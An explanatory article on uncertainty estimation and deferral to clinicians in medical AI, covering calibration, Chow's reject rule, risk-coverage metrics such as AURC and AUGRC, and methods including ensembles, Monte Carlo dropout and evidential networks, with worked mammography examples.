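# Uncertainty estimation and deferral to clinicians in medical AI

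## What it means for a medical AI to be uncertain and to hand a case over

Uncertainty estimation in medical AI means giving each prediction an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Deferral means handing a case to a clinician instead of letting the AI decide it. A hospital that wants an AI to decide some cases alone needs a way to choose them, and the uncertainty score is the obvious basis for that choice. A deferral rule is the procedure that determines whether the AI or a clinician decides each case.

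Engineers who built machines to read printed characters worked out the basic rule in the 1950s. Medical research on it is much more recent and mostly uses images. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies that estimated the uncertainty of deep learning models (AI built from many-layered neural networks). Of these, 24 dealt with medical imaging, and the studies rarely used their uncertainty estimates to help clinicians or patients judge how far to trust a prediction.

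### One mammogram, four options

A woman attends breast screening in Germany, where two radiologists independently read four X-ray images, two of each breast. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, if either radiologist finds the images suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. Suppose an AI also reads her mammogram and gives it a 4% probability of cancer. The screening centre has set the AI to recommend recall at 5% or above, so its answer is "no recall", by a margin of one percentage point.

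The system can do four things with that answer:

- It can predict. The radiologist sees "no recall" and nothing more.
- It can predict with a flag, a mark beside the prediction to say that it is uncertain.
- It can abstain, which means that the AI gives no prediction for this mammogram. Some systems tell the radiologist that the AI has withheld an answer and others show nothing.
- It can defer. The radiologist decides this case, while the AI decides other cases alone.

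When the AI serves as an aid, the radiologist still reads every mammogram under the first three options. The whole appeal of deferral is that it spares the radiologist some of that reading. For this woman, abstention and deferral may look identical, since a radiologist reads her images without help in both cases. They differ for the mammograms on which the AI is confident, which a radiologist still reads under abstention but not under deferral. The AI's reading of those mammograms is final under deferral, so nobody catches a silent failure, meaning a wrong prediction that the uncertainty score does not mark as doubtful.

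Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, studied a form of deferral that sets two thresholds on the AI's output. The AI would classify exams below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious, and a radiologist would decide the rest. They calculated the results from decisions that radiologists had already made in routine screening, and did not test the method in a clinic.

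### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test finds, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Leibig and colleagues measured both on exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. When the AI decided every case itself, it had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for a single radiologist. The radiologists' sensitivity is probably slightly overstated, because the data included only cancers that screening had detected and so left out any that both readers missed.

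The probability that an alarm is correct depends not only on sensitivity and specificity but also on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, then among 10,000 women the AI would find about 51 of the 60 cancers and raise about 865 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 18 would be a cancer. Prevalence was much higher in the external test set, at 3.4% (2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams). With the same sensitivity and specificity, about one alarm in four would then be a cancer. This is why Leibig and colleagues reweighted their exams to match the real screening population before reporting results.

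### Why an output of 80% may not mean 80%

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a mammography AI is calibrated, about 4 in 100 of the women it assigns a 4% probability of cancer have cancer. A poorly calibrated model can still rank patients well from low risk to high.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. They ranked patients almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, notes that calibration, which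 would reveal such overestimation, is the performance measure that studies of machine learning models in medicine most often omit.

A typical neural network's outputs look like probabilities because its last step applies a formula, the softmax, that turns raw scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. The softmax doesn't guarantee that these numbers are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the network's predictions are correct.

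Training then pushes the network's output probabilities towards 0 and 1. The usual penalty for each training image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The penalty is 0.105 at a probability of 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore cuts the penalty about tenfold, even though the network's answer was already correct. A large network can raise its probabilities in this way on almost all its training images, and its probabilities on new images become too extreme as well.

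*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that a 110-layer network's average confidence on everyday photographs was well above its accuracy. Late in the training of such a network, its error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its calibration got worse.

That finding is now dated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models and found that several newer designs were both accurate and well calibrated, so large networks are not inevitably overconfident. They also point out that the standard training penalty would produce perfect calibration with unlimited data, but limited data and a poor match between model and problem prevent this. However, these models were also tested on everyday photographs, and their calibration generally worsened when the researchers degraded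 the images, though more slowly in the newer designs.

A change in prevalence can spoil the calibration of any model, however good it was at first. Suppose a network learns from equal numbers of cancers and normal mammograms and is perfectly calibrated on that mix. An output of 80% then means odds of 4 to 1 for cancer. Move the network to screening, where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer. The odds before anyone looks at the image drop from 1 to 1 to 6 to 994, and the odds for the image shrink by the same factor, to 4 × 6/994 = 0.024. The true probability behind the output of 80% is now 2.4%. (This assumes that cancers and healthy breasts look the same in both places.)

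Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the effect of changing prevalence on 30 medical image tasks. They resampled the test images to vary the class ratio from balanced up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and decision thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to the resampled images. Of 53 earlier publications that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on early oesophageal cancer, still describes common development practice as handling the problem poorly.

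### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, are a likely example. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women (68.9%), they found no sign of cancer even in hindsight. If those mammograms contain no sign of cancer, training a model on more images won't help it detect one, although the radiologists' failure to see a sign doesn't quite prove that there is none.

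Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. For example, a network trained on few mammograms of women with breast implants will be unreliable on such images, even when they are clear to a radiologist.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Loftus and colleagues note that noisy data also make it harder to find the right model, so one kind of uncertainty increases the other. Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on the data the system is given. For example, an ultrasound scan of the same breast might resolve a case that the mammogram leaves uncertain.

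The distinction matters for deferral because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different detectors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right answer, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. A middling output probability can reveal ambiguity, but a novel input may not produce one, since a network can give a very confident output for an image unlike any it was trained on.

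The two kinds of uncertainty also differ in what a handover can achieve. A radiologist may easily read a clear image that the network never learned to read. But when the image itself is ambiguous, deferral helps only if the radiologist has or can get more information, such as earlier mammograms or another test.

### Chow's rule

The original deferral rule comes from C. K. Chow. His *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) studied machines that could refuse to classify a character, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out how the error rate falls as the refusal rate rises. Engineers called the refusal a "reject". Highleyman (1962), writing about the same kind of machine, did not count a reject as an error.

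In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the general rule is to abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from rejecting the case. In the simplest version, every error has a loss of 1 and every rejection has a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through c = 0.2, where the machine answers only if the probability of one class is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and rejects the cases in between.

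Medical errors are seldom equally serious. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, and set the penalty at 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. Calling the patient healthy carries a penalty of 20 if she is ill, so the average penalty is 20p. Calling her ill carries a penalty of 1 if she is healthy, so the average is 1 − p. The penalty for deferral is always 0.5.

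| Disease probability p | Call healthy (20p) | Call ill (1 − p) | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Call healthy |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Call ill |

Calling the patient healthy has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.025, the point where 20p reaches the 0.5 loss from deferring. Calling her ill has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.5, where 1 − p falls below 0.5. The rule defers cases between these thresholds, so a radiologist decides the case of the woman whose mammogram gave p = 0.04. If the AI could not defer, it should recall patients only when p is at least 1/21, or about 4.8%, so it would not recall her.

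The deferral band is not centred on 0.5, so the rule defers a patient at p = 0.03, for whom the AI is 97% sure of its answer, but lets the AI decide a patient at p = 0.60, for whom it is only 60% sure. A system that deferred its least confident predictions would do the opposite. The width of the band depends on the penalty assigned to using a clinician's time. With a penalty of 0.25, the band would run from 0.0125 to 0.75, and with a penalty of about 0.95 or more, no case would be worth deferring.

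This reasoning assumes that p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors. The network trained on equal numbers of cancers and normal mammograms shows how serious the resulting mistakes can be. When it outputs 80%, the rule classifies the woman as ill. Her true probability is 2.4%, just under the lower limit, so calling her healthy would have had the lowest expected loss. The miscalibrated output puts her case above the deferral band instead of below it, and no radiologist looks at it before the AI decides.

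Chow's rule also applies the same penalty to every deferral. The 0.5 doesn't change with the difficulty of the case or the skill of the clinician. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove in *Predict Responsibly* that a broader rule reduces to one of this type when the human decision-maker has the same expected loss on every example. They imagine a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and defers those cases to a doctor who is even worse at detecting them. Chow's rule would keep deferring these cases. Later rules model the clinician's errors to avoid this.

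The mammography figures suggest that the simplification is substantial. If a radiologist who misses 12.8% of cancers reads a case with p = 0.4, the expected loss from missed cancers alone is 20 × 0.4 × 0.128 = 1.02. That is twice the fixed loss for deferral and more than the expected loss of 0.6 if the AI calls the case ill. This estimate is rough because radiologists miss different shares of easy and hard cancers.

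A deferral system depends on two assumptions, and either can fail. One is that the uncertainty score identifies the AI's errors. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it did not. The researchers asked eight AI models that answer questions about images whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident each model was. On scans from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour, no confidence threshold brought any model's error rate on accepted answers down to 5% or less, even though the researchers could choose the threshold after seeing the results.

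Clinicians also have to do well on the cases they receive. Leibig and colleagues assume they do in their calculation, which reuses decisions that radiologists made without AI while reading the ordinary stream of exams, including easy ones. Radiologists who receive only the exams the AI would not decide may do better or worse.

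## Measuring whether the uncertain cases are the wrong ones

An uncertainty score is useful for deferral only if the AI's errors are concentrated among the cases it scores as most uncertain. Researchers check this on a test set, a collection of cases that have known answers and were not used to train the AI. Their main tool is the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk (the AI's error rate on the cases it decides itself) against coverage (the share of cases it decides).

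### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

Suppose we rank ten test cases from most confident (lowest uncertainty score) to least confident, and the AI is wrong on the cases ranked 6, 9 and 10. We accept the top case and calculate the error rate, then do the same for the top two, and so on until we have accepted all ten. Each step gives one point on the curve.

| Cases accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk (errors ÷ accepted cases) | Errors ÷ all ten cases |
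|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10% to 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 2/9 = 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 3/10 = 0.300 | 0.3 |

The AI is wrong on 30% of cases if it decides all of them. If it defers the two cases it is least confident about, it is wrong on 12.5% of the rest, and if it defers half, it is wrong on none of the rest.

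No ordering could have done better at 80% coverage, because an AI with only seven right answers must have at least one wrong answer among any eight. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real systems against this best possible ordering, in which every correct prediction comes before every wrong one. For an AI with 70% accuracy, the ideal curve stays at zero error up to 70% coverage. The ten cases fall short of the ideal only at 60% and 70%, because of the error at rank 6. Real systems fall short of this standard because it requires a score that picks out every error, and some images are too ambiguous for that.

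### One number for the whole curve

A hospital can choose a coverage and read off the selective risk there. Researchers comparing methods usually want a single number, and most use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out the simplest version, which averages the selective risks over all the steps. For the ten cases, that is (0.167 + 0.143 + 0.125 + 0.222 + 0.300)/10 = 0.096.

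The AURC depends on how one computes the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area underneath by the width of the range the points span. This would give 0.090 for the same ten cases, or 0.081 without the division. AURCs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same method.

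*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found that an earlier public implementation treated cases with tied confidences as if they had an order, which added noise to the curve. *ShiftGuard* (2026) deals with this by using the expected risk over random orderings of the tied cases. Rounding can also create ties. When a network's confidence is very close to 1, the computer may round it to exactly 1 and lose the order among the network's most confident predictions. Jaeger and colleagues tested this with a highly accurate network on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. With the same network and photographs, the AURC was 0.00095 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.0035 in the standard 32-bit arithmetic.

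A more basic problem with AURC is that it gives more weight to errors at more confident ranks. The error at rank 6 raises the selective risk at every step from 60% coverage onwards and adds 0.065 to the AURC, while the error at rank 10 adds 0.010. An error at rank 1 would add 0.293, because the selective risk at the first step would be 100%. Moving an error from rank 2 to rank 1 therefore adds 0.1, nine times as much as moving one from rank 10 to rank 9. The imbalance remains in large test sets. By the formula in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025), an error at the edge of the most confident 1% of cases has 6.6 times the weight of one in the middle of the ranking.

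Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a replacement. They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, not just the accepted ones, and call the result the generalised risk (last column of the table). The area under that curve is the AUGRC, and for the ten cases it is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/10 = 0.08. This is the share of all cases that end as silent failures, averaged over every possible coverage. Each place that an error moves up the ranking now adds the same 0.01 to the AUGRC. The three errors would give 0.06 even in the best possible order, and the other 0.02 comes from having an error at rank 6 instead of rank 8.

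AURC and AUGRC can favour different systems. Suppose two AIs each rank ten cases from most to least confident. The first is wrong on the cases ranked 1, 9 and 10, and the second on those ranked 5, 6, 7 and 8. Both order their cases equally well, because a correct prediction outranks a wrong one in two-thirds of all possible correct-wrong pairs. The first is more accurate, with three errors against four. Yet the second has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.231 against 0.324, while the first has the better AUGRC, at 0.13 against 0.18.

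AURC's ranking has some merit here, because at 40% coverage the AI with four errors makes no mistakes, while the AI with three gets one case in four wrong. A hospital that wants the AI to decide only the cases it is surest of should prefer the one with four errors. At 80% coverage, though, that AI is wrong on half of the cases it decides, compared with one in eight for the other. An average over all coverages doesn't show which AI is better at the one coverage a hospital will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives the same warning about a system that does best at 50% to 70% coverage and falls behind at 80%.

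The choice of measure can substantially change the results of research comparisons. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, one of them medical (tissue slides), and the top three scores changed on five of the six when they used AUGRC instead of AURC. On CIFAR-10, one method was more accurate than another and better at ranking its errors as less certain than its correct answers, but it still had the worse AURC. The cause was a handful of very confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Medical test sets can have the same problem, because AURC counts a case as the worst kind of error when the AI is confidently right but the reference standard is wrong.

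### Separating right predictions from wrong ones

Another common measure, the failure-detection AUROC, does not use coverage. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. (Medical papers more often use AUROC to measure how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones.) The original ten cases contain seven correct predictions and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Only two pairs are in the wrong order, because the error at rank 6 has a higher confidence than the correct predictions at ranks 7 and 8. The AUROC is therefore 19/21, or 0.905.

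Now suppose the AI is also wrong on the cases at ranks 7 and 8, so its accuracy drops from 70% to 50%. But all its errors now rank below all its correct predictions, so its failure-detection AUROC rises to a perfect 1. AURC, however, worsens from 0.096 to 0.177, and AUGRC from 0.08 to 0.15.

This happens outside toy examples because many ways of computing uncertainty also change the network, and therefore which cases it gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues re-examined ConfidNet, which adds a trained component that estimates how far to trust each prediction. Its inventors had reported a higher failure-detection AUROC than for dropout, a method that averages repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this but also found that dropout made the network more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, dropout had the better AURC, 0.067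 against 0.073. AURC has its own flaw, but dropout also had the better AUGRC in the figures that Traub and colleagues later published for the same comparison (0.053 against 0.058).

Jaeger and colleagues had recommended AURC as the main measure, and three of the four later co-wrote the paper that introduced its replacement. Their other criticisms of evaluation practice still stand. Researchers mostly tested uncertainty scores on images from the same source as the training data, which lack many realistic causes of error. Work on out-of-distribution inputs tested whether a score could detect unfamiliar images, not whether it could detect the AI's errors on them. An AI may read an image from a new scanner correctly, in which case deferring it wastes a clinician's time.

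### A calibrated model can be useless for deferral

A model can be calibrated even if its confidence scores don't separate its errors from its correct answers. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of cases and gives every case a confidence of 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, but every case is tied, so a hospital can only defer at random, and the expected selective risk is 30% at any coverage.

An AI can also rank cases usefully but be badly calibrated. If the ten cases had confidences from 99.9% down to 99.0%, in the same order as before, the risk-coverage curve wouldn't change, since it depends only on the order. But calibration would be terrible, with an average confidence of about 99% and an accuracy of 70%. The usual summary of calibration, expected calibration error, groups predictions with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group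 size. It would be about 0.29 here, compared with zero for the useless AI.

Most methods of improving calibration therefore do little for deferral. Temperature scaling, the most widely used, divides the network's raw scores by a single constant before the softmax. This cannot change the order of the cases when there are two classes, and changes it only a little when there are more. When Rabanser and Papernot tried it with three networks on CIFAR-100, calibration improved in all three, but the distance from the ideal curve hardly changed. Some methods do harm, such as histogram binning, which creates ties by replacing all the confidences in an interval with one value.

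Whether a hospital needs calibration depends on its deferral rule. Chow's rule compares expected losses, so it needs accurate probabilities. A rule that lets the AI decide its most confident 80% of cases only needs the cases ranked by confidence. Jaeger and colleagues point out that even a rule that limits the error rate doesn't need calibration, because one can pick the confidence threshold using a separate set of cases with known answers. They tried this on CIFAR-100 with a target error rate of 15%. The limit held on new photographs from the same source but began to fail once they corrupted the images.

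Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found a similar mismatch in intensive care data. They trained models to recognise 25 conditions from chest X-rays and patient records. Their main model had a low overall calibration error and an AUROC of 0.739 for telling patients with a condition from patients without it. When the model could withhold its uncertain predictions, its AUROC averaged over different coverages was lower, at 0.705. Temperature scaling did not change that average. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised it to 0.764, even though the overall calibration error more than doubled. The size of the gain is uncertain because these averages have large spreads, roughly 0.10 to 0.14. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the mismatch to miscalibration within classes, which is worst for the rarer conditions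 and does not show in the overall calibration error.

### When the disease is rare

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An AI defers 100 patients and is wrong on 2 of the remaining 900, so its selective risk is 0.2%. Three very different systems could produce this low figure.

| What the AI does with its 900 patients | Sensitivity on accepted cases | Specificity on accepted cases | Share of ill patients deferred |
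|---|---|---|---|
| Calls all of them healthy | 0% (0 of 2) | 100% | 93% (28 of 30) |
| Misses two ill patients | 92% (22 of 24) | 100% | 20% (6 of 30) |
| Raises two false alarms | 100% (24 of 24) | 99.8% | 20% (6 of 30) |

The AI that calls everyone healthy has not recognised a single case of the disease. Its accuracy is high because nearly all the ill patients have gone to a clinician. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) reports a glaucoma study in which one model learned to defer mostly positive images. Sending 28 of 30 ill patients to a clinician may suit a hospital that only wants the AI to clear healthy people, but the curve would badly mislead a hospital that expected the AI to diagnose the disease.

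The other two systems differ in the harm they do. If a missed disease has a penalty of 20 and a false alarm has a penalty of 1, two misses total 40 and two false alarms total 2, but both pairs raise selective risk by the same amount. *UtilityBench* (2026), which studies language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC, while their errors carry different penalties.

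A study of a rare disease should therefore report sensitivity and specificity on accepted cases, as well as the share of ill patients that the AI defers. Wundram and Baumgartner report that share alongside balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The AI that calls everyone healthy would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

These figures also need confidence intervals at the coverage the hospital plans to use. In the example, the 95% interval for the selective risk runs from 0.03% to 0.8%. The interval for a sensitivity of 22 out of 24 is much wider, from 73% to 99%, because the test set, though large, contains few ill patients and deferral removes some of them. According to Rabanser and Papernot, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes about four times as many.

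Many researchers compute intervals with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this a few hundred times. This method fails when the resampled predictions contain no errors. In the ten-case example, the AI made no mistakes at 50% coverage, so resampling those five correct predictions would give an error rate of zero every time. An exact calculation gives an interval from 0 to 52%.

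### The cases the AI hands over

All these measures score the AI on the cases it keeps. At 80% coverage, the AI in the original ten-case example decides eight cases, gets one wrong and defers the other two. If the clinician gets both deferred cases right, one patient in ten receives a wrong answer. If the clinician gets both wrong, three in ten receive a wrong answer, which is no better than letting the AI decide all ten cases. The selective risk is 1/8 either way.

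AUGRC doesn't give the combined error rate of the AI and clinician, although it divides by all the cases. The generalised risk at 80% coverage is 0.1, which equals the combined error rate only if the clinician makes no mistakes on the deferred cases. To find the combined error rate, researchers need clinicians' answers on those cases.

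## Ensembles, dropout and other ways to compute uncertainty, and how they compare

The simplest uncertainty score uses the probabilities a classifier already outputs for each diagnosis, so it needs no extra training or runs. Most alternatives train several networks, or run one network several times on the same image, and measure how much the outputs vary. This can multiply the computation by five or more, which is worthwhile only if the extra runs catch errors that the simplest score misses.

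### Scores that need one run

Softmax confidence is the highest probability in the network's output, and subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score. *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images* follows a typical rule and flags a brain scan for possible expert review when softmax confidence is below 0.70.

Entropy, measured in bits, is the sum of every diagnosis's probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. With two diagnoses it runs from 0, when one has a probability of 1, to 1 bit, when both have 0.5, and it ranks cases exactly as softmax confidence does. With three diagnoses the rankings can differ. A patient with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit, while a patient with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a confidence of 0.6 and an entropy of 1.37 bits. A rule that uses confidence would defer the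 first patient before the second, and a rule that uses entropy would do the reverse.

After training, temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant. Engineers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit cases the network did not train on. Suppose the raw scores for a mammogram are 2 for cancer and 0 for no cancer, which the softmax turns into a cancer probability of 0.88. With a constant of 2, the scores become 1 and 0, the probability falls to 0.73, and the entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits. Dividing every mammogram's scores by the same constant moves all the probabilities towards 50% but keeps their order the same.

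An evidential network also needs only one run, but it outputs an amount of evidence for each diagnosis instead of a probability. The usual version for classification adds 1 to each amount. Each diagnosis's share of the total is its probability, and the number of diagnoses divided by the total is the uncertainty score. Evidence of 8 for cancer and 0 for no cancer becomes 9 and 1, so the probability of cancer is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 2/10 = 0.2. Evidence of 89 and 9 becomes 90 and 10, which gives the same probability but an uncertainty of 0.02, a difference that a softmax output of 0.9 can't express.

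In *ClinNet*, Li and Zhou (2026) used an evidential network to grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays from 0 to 4. Their version treats the grade as a point on a continuous scale and outputs four numbers: γ, the predicted grade, and ν, α and β, which together describe how uncertain that prediction is. ClinNet graded 76.9% of X-rays correctly, compared with 72.0% for the best of eight ordinary networks. Its uncertainty was higher on the X-rays it got wrong, and as Li and Zhou rejected the most uncertain X-rays, accuracy on the remainder rose steadily. But they did not check whether softmax confidence would have caught the same errors. They also used only one dataset, and the paper has a placeholder in place of the dataset's name.

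Li and Zhou call their score epistemic, but the split between epistemic uncertainty and ambiguity depends partly on how the engineers set an extra training term. In the standard formulas for such networks, the variance due to ambiguity is β/(α − 1) and the epistemic variance, which is due to limited knowledge, is β/(ν(α − 1)). The main training penalty depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. If α = 2, then ν = 1 and β = 1 give variances of 1 and 1, while ν = 4 and β = 1.6 give 1.6 and 0.4. The expression β(1 + ν)/ν equals 2 in both cases, so the main penalty is the same whatever the true grade. Only the extra term, which pushes the network towards low evidence values, favours one split over the other. The total may still be a useful uncertainty score.

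### Scores that need repeated runs

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which makes the network less likely to fit quirks of the training images. Engineers normally turn dropout off for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network many times, each time with different units switched off. The average output is the prediction, and the standard deviation of the outputs can serve as the uncertainty score.

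Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, applied this to photographs of the retina. The network correctly called one photograph healthy, with an average probability of disease of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. It wrongly called another diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The method suits hospitals that already have a network, provided it was built with dropout. A weakness is that the spread depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer chose, and a rate of zero would give no spread.

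A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, that engineers train separately on the same images from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to match on images like those in the training set and can differ on others. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as using one. A shallow ensemble avoids most of the extra computation by sharing one network and duplicating only its final layers.

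SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) is meant to produce something like an ensemble from one training run. Engineers train a network almost to the end, then continue with large steps so that its weights keep moving around a good solution, and save the weights at intervals. They use the average and spread of the saved weights to define a Gaussian distribution. To make a prediction, they draw several sets of weights from that distribution, run the image through each network and average the outputs. These networks all lie close to one solution, whereas the members of a deep ensemble can be far apart.

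Test-time augmentation runs the same network on several altered copies of an image, for instance slightly rotated, cropped or brightened, and measures the spread of the outputs. The alterations must not affect the diagnosis. A small rotation of a chest X-ray is harmless, but a mirror image puts the heart on the wrong side. A low spread is only weak evidence that the prediction is correct, because a network can make the same mistake on every copy.

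| Method | What engineers train | Runs per image | Usual uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or entropy | One network | 1 | 1 minus the highest probability, or the entropy |
| Temperature scaling | One network and one constant | 1 | The same, after rescaling |
| Evidential network | One network with a special penalty | 1 | Lack of evidence |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | Several to 100 | Spread of the outputs, or entropy of their average |
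| Deep ensemble | About five networks | About 5 | As for dropout |
| SWAG | One network, with extra training to collect weights | Several to 30 | As for dropout |
| Test-time augmentation | One network | One per altered copy | As for dropout |

Running a model extra times matters little in breast screening, where nobody needs the result within a second, but it is an obstacle when an AI has to keep up with live video from an endoscope.

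### Splitting entropy into ambiguity and disagreement

Any method that produces several outputs for one image allows a further calculation. Average the probabilities and take the entropy of the average, which is the total entropy. Then take the entropy of each output separately and average those, which gives the expected entropy. The difference is the mutual information:

mutual information = entropy of the average output − average entropy of the outputs

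Expected entropy is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information epistemic uncertainty. Consider three ensembles reading a mammogram.

| Probability of cancer from each network | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| All 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

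When every network in an ensemble outputs 0.5, the networks agree that the image is ambiguous, so the case calls for more information, such as another test or a repeat image if this one is blurred. When half the networks output 0.99 and half output 0.01, each prediction is confident, but the networks have learned different things about similar images. That case should go to a radiologist and would also be worth adding to the training set.

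A hospital that had trained only one of the divided networks would get 0.99 or 0.01, with no sign that the prediction was unreliable. This is the main argument for ensembles. But disagreement is a poor deferral score by itself. Mutual information is zero both when all the networks output 0.5 and when they all output 0.99, so a rule based on it alone would let the AI decide a case that every network scored at 0.5. The standard deviation that Leibig and colleagues used has the same problem in principle. A rule based on total entropy would defer both of the mammograms with an average of 0.5, and how much the networks disagree could then be used to decide what happens to each one next.

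In practice, it is doubtful that these methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and found none whose scores measured the two kinds separately. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, reached a similar conclusion on chest X-rays. With almost every method they tested, expected entropy and mutual information were significantly correlated across images.

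That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither part can exceed the total entropy, so both are low for an easy image on which every network outputs 0.99. The two parts will therefore tend to rise together across any mix of easy and hard images, even if each measures the right thing.

Baur and colleagues also altered some X-rays with noise, blur, dark corners and covered patches, then checked which part of the entropy, mutual information or expected entropy, better identified the altered ones. They expected mutual information to do better because such images were not in the training data, but for several methods expected entropy did as well or better. Mutual information was better with both types of network for only a few methods, including deep and shallow ensembles. However, noise and blur also destroy information, and Baur and colleagues give motion artefacts as an example of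 aleatoric uncertainty, so expected entropy may be correct to rise on a blurred X-ray.

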